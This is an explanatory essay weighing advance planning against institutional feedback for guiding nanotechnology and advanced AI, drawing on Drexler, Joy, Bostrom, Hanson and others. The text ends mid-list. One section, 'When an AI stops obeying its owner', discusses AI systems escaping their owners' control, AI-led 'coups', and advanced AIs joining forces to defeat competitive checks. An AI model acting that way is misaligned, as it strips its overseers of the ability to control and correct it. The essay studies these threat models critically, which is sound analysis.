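# Planning ahead or learning from institutional feedback: two ways to guide transformative technologies

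## The question and how it arose

A society can try to keep a powerful technology safe through advance planning or institutional feedback. Advance planning means analysing the technology's likely dangers and choosing rules, designs or research to address them before harm occurs. With institutional feedback, courts, markets, insurers, regulators, the press and voters correct the technology in response to what it does. Most technologies get some of both, but the mix becomes contentious for transformative technologies, which could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument took its present form around two of them, molecular nanotechnology (making things by placing individual molecules) and advanced artificial intelligence.

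### The two approaches in one drug

The history of the painkiller Vioxx includes both approaches. Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it must test the drug on people, and the Food and Drug Administration must judge the results. This is a before-the-fact ("ex ante") rule, a requirement that applies before any harm, such as a licence, a test or a ban. The agency approved Vioxx in 1999. Five years later, a longer trial showed that patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of patients on a placebo, and its maker, Merck, took it off the market. Tens of thousands of people sued, and in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. The lawsuits rested on after-the-fact ("ex post") liability, a duty to pay for harm once it has happened.

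The choice between planning and feedback is different from the choice between before-the-fact rules and liability, because a before-the-fact rule can itself be a response to feedback. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and Congress responded the next year with a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The country could learn this way because the disaster left everyone else alive and Congress able to act. People who favour advance planning for transformative technologies fear an unrecoverable failure, such as human extinction, after which society could not repair the damage and try again.

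### What Drexler meant by an assembler

That fear entered public debate about nanotechnology largely through *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular science book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler observed that chemists mostly stir molecules together in a liquid and let them collide, so they have little control over where a new piece attaches to a large molecule. A ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, by contrast follows instructions on a strand of RNA to link amino acids in a specific order. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible, and he proposed to go beyond the ribosome in stages. Engineers would first design new proteins to serve as tools, then use them to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials, able to work in a vacuum or in acid.

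A machine of this second generation would grip a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let a bond form, and repeat this at the next spot. Drexler's device would attach many kinds of molecule wherever the design required them, whereas a ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain. He called it an assembler and expected it to build almost anything that natural law allows, "including more assemblers".

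Self-copying made the idea both attractive and frightening. If machines make more machines, almost all goods become very cheap. But a copying machine that escaped might spread like bacteria, without the predators and diseases that keep bacteria in check. Drexler warned that such replicators could destroy the biosphere within days, which others called the "grey goo" problem. He expected the technology within ten to fifty years and argued against waiting to see whether it came, because waiting might cause millions of deaths and "perhaps end life on Earth".

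Drexler later changed the design. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded when the book appeared, further analysis showed that swarms of microscopic replicating assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. He came to picture a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, fed with industrial chemicals. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that he had published a paper that year conceding that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Runaway replicators remained physically possible, but a manufacturer would have no reason to make one. That weakens the case for fearing an industrial accident, but does much less to ease fears of an arms race or a deliberate attack. Nobody has built either the assembler or the desktop factory, and some scientists, including the chemist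 Richard Smalley, have doubted that anyone can.

The nanotechnology on sale today consists of nanomaterials, substances with useful properties that come from their tiny structure. Examples are the very fine mineral particles in sunscreens and the carbon nanotubes that manufacturers mix into plastics to strengthen them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy counts nanomaterials as nanotechnology in the broad sense but excludes them from atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for Drexler's goal, because they don't provide a programmable way to make large objects. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that the word "nanotechnology" now often refers to substantially unrelated materials science. A good safety record for nanotubes would therefore tell us little about how society would cope with assemblers.

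The same book also raised worries about AI, because each technology looked likely to speed up the other. Assemblers would build far smaller and faster computers. A machine that can build almost any arrangement of atoms is of limited use until someone works out which arrangements are worth building, and Drexler looked to machine intelligence to do much of that design work. The Foresight Institute has linked the two technologies ever since. When it started a blog on nanotechnology in May 2000, the first post was about a document on how to build an AI that could understand and rewrite its own code.

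### Joy's warning and the reply

A month earlier, an article by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had brought the question to a much larger audience. Joy had read Drexler in the 1980s and come away cheerful. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, and he went back to software. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He reread Drexler, noticed the chapters on danger that he had mostly forgotten, and wrote the article, which appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*.

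Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the dangerous inventions of the twentieth century because their products can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and a large, conspicuous industry, but he expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Companies were developing them for profit, outside the government laboratories where secrecy and control had at least been possible. He also argued that each advance would look sensible by itself, so great power and danger could build up without any single step that anyone would think to stop. He wrote that society was heading into this with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

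Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. He recalled Churchill's joke that Americans do the right thing after trying every alternative, and objected that with these technologies it might be too late by then.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied the same month. Drexler had worked with colleagues of theirs on computer simulations of molecular devices, and they accepted that such devices were feasible in theory. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) said that Joy saw the danger clearly but missed the means of controlling it, because he was looking at the technology alone. They argued that governments, courts, social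 movements and markets redirect technologies all the time. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties had greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power.

The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Joy's plan depended on institutions, since somebody would have to verify that laboratories had given up the forbidden work. Brown and Duguid praised the planned effort that headed off the Y2K computer bug, and in a longer version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they called for radically new institutions to meet the challenge. In their account, Joy himself helps by raising an alarm that spurs society to prove him wrong.

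Brown and Duguid disagreed with Joy about when controls would have to take effect. They thought the steps from a laboratory result to a global catastrophe were very large, with regulation and detours along the way, so society would have many chances to respond. Joy thought the last step might be small and sudden. Readers will probably side with whichever account seems more likely to them, but neither article offered much evidence for its own. At the time, the US government was putting more than $400 million a year into nanoscale research and promising sweeping benefits. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, judged those promises as immoderate as Joy's prediction of disaster.

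### Collingridge's dilemma

Twenty years before this exchange, David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England had described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He pointed out that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming while they can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He continued that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive.

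A technology's effects are hard to know early on because many of them depend on how people use it, and few people are using it yet. The technology is hard to control later because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, groups with an interest in its survival have by then formed around it. Even a successful late correction can be costly. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing its genetically engineered corn, StarLink. After StarLink got into other crops, Brown and Duguid reported that the cleanup was costing the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

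Planning is difficult because its advocates must choose what to restrict when they know least. Suppose governments had taken Joy's advice in 2000 and halted work on molecular electronics, which he saw as a step toward the assembler. They would have given up whatever that research produced to guard against a machine that he thought quite likely within twenty years but that still did not exist in 2020.

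Advocates of feedback have the opposite difficulty, because their method waits for evidence, which comes after firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology. For most products, the delay makes correction harder than it might have been. If a failure is unrecoverable, however, the evidence could arrive at the same time as the catastrophe, when it would be too late to correct anything.

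The dilemma is only a tendency, though, and people can work against it. Knowledge and entrenchment both grow gradually, so there is a middle period when some evidence is available and some choices are still open. A clinical trial deliberately creates such a period by giving a drug to a few thousand people before millions take it. Collingridge similarly advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after discovering a mistake. It is much less clear whether anyone could run a comparable trial of a self-copying machine, or of an AI system more capable than its testers.

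### Three separate questions

Much of the argument since 2000 has conflated three questions with different answers: whether the future can be known, whether early action works, and whether late action comes in time.

Confident forecasts have a poor record. Brown and Duguid cite experts who predicted in 1974 that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100. Joy likewise expected too much of nanotechnology. But Brown and Duguid underestimated AI. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and within about two decades millions of people were holding conversations with language models. Such errors matter for people who rely on feedback as well as for planners, because both have to predict how much time there will be to respond.

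Early action can fail even when people see a danger coming. Joy describes the physicists who understood in 1945 that an arms race was likely. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, helped draft a proposal to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency. The United States presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

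Early action can also succeed without a precise forecast. Guston and Sarewitz give the example of hurricanes. Nobody can predict a particular storm far in advance, but building codes, land-use rules and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The example only partly supports the planners' case, because engineers have observed hundreds of hurricanes but never an escaped assembler.

Whether late action comes in time depends on how quickly the harm develops and how quickly people can respond. Consumers could turn against genetically modified food because they encountered it in shops over several years and could refuse to buy it. Guston and Sarewitz recommend making small, informed decisions and watching the results, but say this works only where people can monitor the system well. A replicator that spread in days would move too fast for any court to stop it. A technology that did its damage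 over decades would give institutions more time to act, though perhaps also more opposition from its defenders.

Keeping the questions separate guards against concluding that waiting is safe because many predictions have failed, or that a particular plan would help because the possible consequences of waiting are frightening. Both approaches may be inadequate for some technologies.

The disagreement then narrows to questions that evidence can help answer. One is how far ahead people can foresee a technology's dangers, which may be easier than predicting when it will arrive. Another is whether the early failures of a transformative technology would be survivable, and visible enough to act as warning shots, incidents that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. The two sides also differ over whether liability can deter a company from risking a catastrophe that it could never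 pay for or that would leave nobody to sue. Past successes and failures of advance planning offer some test of the planners' confidence. The case for relying on institutional feedback depends on how quickly institutions correct themselves once harm has begun. In the case of Vioxx, the correction took five years.

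## The case for planning in advance

Five years is a tolerable delay when enough people survive to sue the company, withdraw the drug and write better rules. Planners worry about failures after which nobody could do these things. Two years after Joy's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out their reasoning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He thought humanity could recover from recessions, and even from a world war fought with conventional weapons. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction would count, and so would a collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt.

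His argument for acting first goes roughly like this:

1. People learned to manage danger by trial and error. Their habits and institutions grew out of long experience with poisonous foods, epidemics, wars, car crashes and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl.
2. This worked because humanity as a whole came through every one of those disasters, and the survivors could change what they did.
3. An existential disaster would leave nobody in a position to do so.
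4. Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it therefore cannot work against existential risks.
5. Society must instead foresee them and act beforehand, accepting the moral and economic costs.

Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. But if it had been possible, detonating the bomb would have been a useless way to find out, and only calculation could have settled the question safely.

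Bostrom also gave reasons to expect too little prevention. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so ordinary fear may be a poor guide to how bad one would be. Reducing the risk benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, and markets tend to undersupply such goods. The harm would also fall on future generations, who cannot pay for prevention or vote for it.

### What the argument leaves open

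The logic is hard to fault because it follows almost directly from the definition. If nobody can recover from a failure, nobody can use its lessons to do better next time. But the definition does not identify which technologies could cause such a failure, and smaller failures could still come first. Institutions could learn from an engineered virus that killed ten thousand people, even if a later virus could kill everybody. So the argument supports acting in advance only where early warnings would be missing, misleading or too late, and it takes evidence to show whether that is true of nanotechnology or AI.

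It also gives planners no method for finding the dangers. Bostrom ranked dangers by his own estimate of their probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and a genetically engineered virus were further down. He offered the order mainly as a starting point for discussion, and added an entry for "something unforeseen" because it would be foolish to think that anyone had imagined everything.

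Bostrom counted a danger as a risk if it had some probability on present knowledge. It could still count if it later proved impossible, as the burning atmosphere did. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but many dangers qualify, and preparing for each takes resources. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people choose whatever gives the best chance of avoiding an existential disaster. To apply it, a government would still need some idea of which dangers are likely and which measures would reduce them.

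### Studying a machine before anyone can build it

Drexler had offered a partial answer in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He agreed that forecasts of a new technology's date and cost are generally wrong. Engineers knew that the space shuttle was possible, yet they misjudged its first launch date by several years and its cost by billions of dollars. However, he argued that people can better predict what a machine could do once built, because that depends on natural law, which does not change. He compared technological competition to a race whose finish line is predictable even though the runners' path and pace are not.

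Drexler argued that the assembler was more like Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings than his flying machines. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, so his bearings were a sound design, although some three hundred years passed before people could make the parts well enough to use them. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody yet had a science of aerodynamics. In the assembler's case, chemists already understood the bonds between atoms, and living cells already contained molecular machines.

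He also pointed out that engineers can tolerate a good deal of ignorance. A bridge designer does not need to know the exact load on a cable, only that it will stay safely below the breaking point. A designer could similarly show on paper that a molecular machine would work, with a margin for error, long before anyone had the tools to make it. Drexler expected companies and governments to do this. Once the first assembler existed, years of finished designs, including designs for weapons, might be built very quickly. People planning defences would need to have done their own design work by then.

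This is a good reason to think that planning does not depend on prophecy, but the method has limits, some of which Drexler acknowledged. Leonardo failed to foresee mechanical computers, so even a well-informed survey of what is possible will have gaps. Knowing what is physically possible also does not show which machines people will want. Self-copying assemblers are consistent with physics, but Drexler later concluded that manufacturers would not need them. The method suits molecular machines better than AI, because much of the danger from an AI system depends on what it would try to do, and there is no theory as settled as chemistry for predicting that.

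### Containment, then defence

Drexler asked whether "monster" technologies would arrive before the "cage" technologies that could hold them. He expected that with assemblers they would, for a period, because a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a system for stopping it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. The best defences would also have to be built with assemblers. Much of his programme was therefore meant to gain time to develop defences.

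Whoever built the first assemblers would first keep them behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space. Engineers would give each replicator a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" not found in nature. (The Foresight Institute later included similar limits in voluntary guidelines.) The public would get limited assemblers, which could make houses or computers but not weapons or dangerous replicators.

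Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely. Drexler imagined them working with these in a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Any attempt to break in would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. Researchers could build even a voracious replicator inside, watch what it did and send out only information. A useful design would leave the laboratory after a public review of its safety. The laboratory is perhaps the cleverest part of the plan, because it would let researchers learn by trial and error again, on a scale small enough that their errors did no harm.

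Drexler thought these measures could only delay the danger, since somebody else would eventually build an unrestricted assembler. Lasting protection would require "active shields", microscopic machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Engineers would develop them by pitting attackers against defenders inside sealed laboratories.

Drexler admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately. His evidence that shields were possible came from comparisons with immune systems, police forces and armies, all of which often succeed. The comparison with immune systems is not very reassuring, because they evolved over a billion years in which enormous numbers of organisms died, and planners believe society would not get the chance to learn that way. Drexler's reply relied on automated engineering systems, which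 did not yet exist, just like the technology they were meant to defend against. He said they might work a million times faster than people and do a million years' worth of design in one year.

Unlike Joy, Drexler did not want to stop the research. He argued that a country that gave it up would hand the lead to one that did not. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and computing to AI, in small, useful steps. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding microscopic machines or software than reactors or missiles. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean fighting countries with nuclear weapons. Drexler preferred to delay selected work while the democracies kept a large enough lead to be careful.

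Bostrom was more willing to endorse force. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that plans for destructive replicators were already on the internet, and that one country refused all controls. If persuasion and pressure failed, he argued, other states would have to act before that country attacked anyone, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". Planners who agree on acting first can therefore still disagree about what to do. Bostrom recommended a pre-emptive strike in a case where another planner expected forcible suppression to end in disaster.

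### Fact forums

Planning in advance depends on getting the technical facts right, and Drexler had little confidence in the existing ways of doing that. Governments appointed expert committees that met in secret, while opposing campaigns recruited their own experts and argued in the press. He proposed "fact forums", an idea he took from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz had advised NASA to reach the Moon by launching parts on several smaller rockets and joining them in orbit. By Drexler's account, an expert committee backed him and nobody answered his arguments, but the report ended up in a White House safe and NASA built its giant rockets.

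In a fact forum, each side would first list what it considered the key facts, in order of importance. A referee would then lead them through rounds of argument and cross-examination, looking for statements that both could accept. Where they still disagreed, a technical panel would write an opinion on what was known and what remained uncertain. The panellists would come from related fields, and both sides would help choose them. The panel would not recommend policies. Two people can agree on how poisonous a pesticide is and still disagree about whether to spray it, and Drexler wanted to leave such decisions to the public and its representatives.

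Kantrowitz tried a version of this procedure at the University of California, Berkeley. A geneticist and a biochemist argued before a panel of graduate students about birth defects and genetic hazards at Love Canal, a chemical dump site. After several weeks of meetings and some public cross-examination, the two scientists and the panel agreed on eleven statements of fact and had a clearer idea of what they still disputed.

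The result was encouraging, but Love Canal was an existing dump, and researchers could study what had happened to the people who lived there. A forum on active shields would have had little to examine except calculations and analogies. It might have caught a bad calculation or shown that two experts disagreed less than they thought, but it could not have supplied the missing evidence. Getting anyone to hold a forum was also a problem. Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan all endorsed the idea as presidential candidates, but Drexler reported that none of them acted on it in office.

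### Why planners want to start early

Getting the facts right is of little use if the danger arrives before a remedy can be arranged. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how long an international agreement can take. Somebody has to explain why it is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms that every country can accept and set up enforcement. One reluctant government can delay the rest for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. Controls could be needed much sooner than that after a danger becomes obvious. Bostrom thought they could even be needed before everybody could see the need for them.

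He cited the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that recognising a danger does not ensure a timely response. It should also worry planners, because if governments could not agree to remove a threat they had all seen demonstrated, it is hard to see why they would agree more readily about one nobody had seen.

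Planners who expect AI to speed up science think that time will become even scarcer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that if the events of the last hundred years had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the American government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had needed to decide within a day.

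Legislatures, courts and elections would not speed up to match the pace of technology. Countries would still have to negotiate treaties, officials would still serve terms of several years, and people would still need time to learn about an unfamiliar subject. Better AI advisers might help, but only if officials already trusted them and were allowed to use them. This is a direct challenge to institutional feedback, because if a court took five years to decide a case, technology would advance in that time as much as it used to in fifty years, and the ruling would apply to technology that was long out of date.

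Another reason to start early is that the first decisions about a technology can be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that protocols and laws from the internet's early days still shape it. The last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years with hardly any change. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each promise now to share the benefits of very advanced AI, since each would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

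But early rules can lock in mistakes just as firmly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time to resolve it. The lock-in argument supports settling a few basic matters early, such as who may hold power over a technology, better than it supports writing detailed technical rules that are likely to go out of date.

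### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Planners who doubt that anyone can stop a profitable technology may still hope to influence which technologies come first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Drexler had earlier written of getting the cages built before the monsters, which is much the same recommendation.

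The idea holds even if bans work imperfectly and people cannot prevent any invention in the long run. If a dangerous virus and its vaccine will both certainly exist one day, it still matters a great deal whether the vaccine exists first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and as much delay as possible in the development of biological weapons. He later wrote that researchers should leave laser uranium enrichment alone, because he thought slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for an easier route to a bomb.

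Many cases are harder to classify. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A funder deciding which research to speed up would probably have considered the pest-control project harmless.

The right order can also depend on contested forecasts. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that society would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could then help build defences against replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. That makes sense if people can make the superintelligence safe in the time available, but hurrying it would be a grave mistake if they cannot. Bostrom has since called differential development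 a difficult strategic task, and he does not think it can solve the problem where attack remains permanently easier than defence.

### The vulnerable world

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

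He illustrated this by imagining a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real one needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are costly and difficult to make. In the imagined history, governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass. They could also have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have worked it out. Sooner or later a few of the many people able to build a bomb would have used one, and others would have followed.

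The example adds to the 2002 argument by showing that feedback can fail even when people live to receive it. After the first city blew up, there would be plenty of survivors, and they would understand exactly what had gone wrong. They might still be unable to prevent the next explosion, because the knowledge needed to cause one would be everywhere and the materials would be in every house.

Bostrom hypothesises that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He sets the threshold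 for devastation far below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade.

General protection would require far more effective policing and far stronger global governance. He described an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that continuously transmits video and sound for computers to check. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Such a system would take years to build, so it would have to be in place before the dangerous invention appeared, perhaps on standby.

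Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis was false. He accepted that such surveillance could protect despots and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace, and he left open whether the added safety would be worth these risks. By his own definition, permanent tyranny could be an existential disaster, so this form of planning might cause one of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent. He also suggested more modest steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody else needs a machine to make it.

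### Planning for the wrong details

Planners admit that much of what they prepare for will not happen as they expect. Drexler expected fact forums to make some memorable mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a diligent forecaster in 1925 could have come close to foreseeing many of the next century's main challenges, and they suspect that most of the technologies ahead are ones nobody has yet imagined.

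They respond by favouring preparations that would be useful against many dangers. Governments could learn to use AI for forecasting and for checking arguments, and officials could study the subject before they have to make urgent decisions. The knowledge and working relationships people gain from a plan can last even if the plan fails. Some measures would be worth taking even if no existential threat ever appeared. Bostrom noted that disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine rehearsals also help against ordinary epidemics.

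The case is most convincing for measures like these, which cost relatively little and have everyday uses. It is much weaker for measures that are expensive, hard to undo and dependent on a single forecast, such as universal surveillance or a pre-emptive war. A planner can answer that extinction would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability justifies very large sacrifices. But the same reasoning would justify large sacrifices to prevent any imaginable disaster, including those that planning itself might cause.

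Some preparation can also wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse advise leaving a problem for later if it will probably arise only after much better AI can help solve it, unless the chance to act will have passed by then. They think work on nanotechnology, the subject of Drexler's original programme, can mostly wait, although they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

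## The case for relying on institutional feedback

The economist Robin Hanson would give similar advice about most work on AI risk. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, he agreed that AI would eventually be a large part of the world and would then deserve a good deal of effort, but he objected to making that effort so early. He thought people should wait until most problems "show themselves in a substantial form" before working on them, and that anyone who wants to start sooner on AI risk should explain why it is an exception.

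### Waiting for the details

Hanson argued for waiting because people will know more later and money they save now will grow. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could have worked hard for decades without producing anything useful, because they knew nothing about the machines or institutions involved. When his interviewers suggested that early work would at least build up a field of research, he replied that it makes sense to build a field only shortly before people need it.

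The example is extreme, since no planner proposes to prepare a thousand years ahead. People who worried about AI in 2019 thought they were closer to the position of physicists in the 1930s. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress since then has made that estimate very hard to defend, but his point about details doesn't depend on it.

Hanson contrasted two ways engineers make machines safer. Car crashes are small, local and frequent, so engineers can wait for them to happen and study them. Nuclear engineers can't wait for accidents, so they imagine failures that have never happened. They go through a plant's design part by part, and then pair by pair, asking what would follow if this pipe burst or that strut broke, and they change the design where the result would be bad. Hanson thought this kind of foresight was worthwhile, but it requires a design with parts to check,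 which the idea of "an AI more capable than people" doesn't provide.

This is a stronger objection to early work on AI than to Drexler's study of assemblers, because Drexler and his colleagues could at least simulate particular molecular devices on a computer.

Hanson still wanted some people to think about the distant problem, partly so that someone would notice when it was getting close. He thought a hundred people would probably be enough, perhaps even ten, and suggested tracking progress so that everyone else would know when to start. He worried that a much larger and louder movement would exhaust the public's patience. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and he expected people to be slow to believe it when it is finally true.

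He accepted one argument for starting at once. If a single AI might go from feeble to overwhelming in one place without warning, people could influence it only beforehand, and they would have to begin immediately because nobody would know the date. He thought such a jump possible but unlikely, because he doubted that AI progress would be so "lumpy", meaning that it would come in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

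### What waiting is worth

Hanson gave no figures for his second reason, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a foundation has $1 million for AI safety and can earn 5 percent a year after inflation, which would give it $2.65 million in 20 years. Suppose also that a dollar spent today, before anyone has designed the machine, does only 30 percent as much good as a dollar spent once engineers have the machine to work on. Spending the $1 million now would then do as much good as spending $300,000 later.

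Waiting gives the foundation almost nine times as much useful work, but only if a warning comes early enough for it to spend the money. If we assume the savings are worthless without such a warning, waiting is the better choice when the chance of getting one is above about 11 percent (0.3 divided by 2.65).

In general, if *u* is the usefulness of a dollar spent early compared with one spent late, *r* the rate of return and *t* the number of years, waiting wins when

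chance of a timely warning > *u* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

With three years to go, $1 million grows to just $1.16 million. Early work would also be more useful, because the machine would probably resemble ones that already exist. If a dollar spent now is 0.8 times as useful as a dollar spent later, the threshold rises to about 69 percent.

| Years to go | Usefulness of early work, per dollar | $1 million becomes | Waiting wins if the chance of a timely warning is above |
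|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | $2.65 million | 11% |
| 20 | 0.8 | $2.65 million | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | $1.16 million | 26% |
| 3 | 0.8 | $1.16 million | 69% |

Someone who thinks there is an even chance of a timely warning should wait in the first three cases and act in the fourth. So the same reasoning can favour waiting in one decade and acting in the next. Researchers can now test AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which puts at least some work on AI much nearer the bottom row than it was in 2019. Hanson always favoured working on concrete problems once they appeared. His argument is still a strong reason not to spend much on assemblers.

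This calculation leaves out several things. The first few researchers on a problem probably achieve more than the last few, which is a reason to spend some money early even when waiting is better overall. Money can't immediately produce people with ten years' experience. Early work might also make a timely warning more likely, as Hanson's tracking system would. But early alarms could do harm if they led people to ignore later ones. Nobody knows how likely a timely warning is, and this is what planners and advocates of feedback disagree about most.

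### When an AI stops obeying its owner

Saving the money makes sense only if society can cope in the meantime. Hanson (2022) argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that it probably can. He assumed that AI would spread much as energy and transport technologies did, with many competing suppliers and gradually improving abilities.

Hanson observed that most of the harm people do to each other today comes through relationships such as those between employer and employee, landlord and tenant, or one army and another. Competition limits this harm, since a worker can find another employer and an army has to reckon with all the armies that might oppose it. If AIs took over some of these roles, the same limits would apply to them, and people would have AI advisers of their own. Hanson added that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much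 worse off for having let them take over so many roles.

Hanson's example of a machine that its owners lose control of is an AI that schedules taxis. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers sometimes stop answering to investors, and generals sometimes stop answering to governments. Hanson thought the usual safeguards against such "coups" were generally good enough. The owners have the most to lose, so they have good reason to keep control. Where bystanders could also get hurt, as with cars, planes and nuclear power plants, he would rely on liability and insurance to cover their losses.

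The taxi example is convincing because the failure is obvious and the firm can switch to something else. The army is a much harder case. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. An AI commanding machines might not face that obstacle, so past coups could be a poor guide.

Competition also works only while the competitors remain separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects very advanced AIs to join forces and defeat such checks, which Hanson finds quite implausible. A more ordinary problem is that many firms may use copies of the same AI model. If the copies share a flaw, a firm gains nothing by replacing one with another.

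Some people fear a slower change, in which AI moves society away from the values and habits that hold it together. Hanson replied that people have said the same about immigration, social media and the freedom of the young, and that every generation has lost control of the next. He thought anyone with this worry should try to slow change in general. That is a fair reply to people who object to any change in human values, but it does little to reassure those who expect AI to change them faster than anything before.

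### Wildavsky and the search for safety

Hanson treats waiting as a good use of money. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the bolder claim in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safe by taking risks and learning from the results. He called the alternative anticipation, which is close to advance planning, and described it in the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* as control by "a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers. He contrasted this with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Banning a suspect drug is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry able to invent treatments for new diseases provides resilience.

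Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a critical review by the sociologist James Short, sets out the three principles behind the argument:

- The principle of uncertainty is that nobody can ever be sure of the consequences of an action.
- The axiom of connectedness is that the same things bring both safety and harm. A new drug may cure some patients and injure others, so a government that blocks it to prevent the injuries also prevents the cures.
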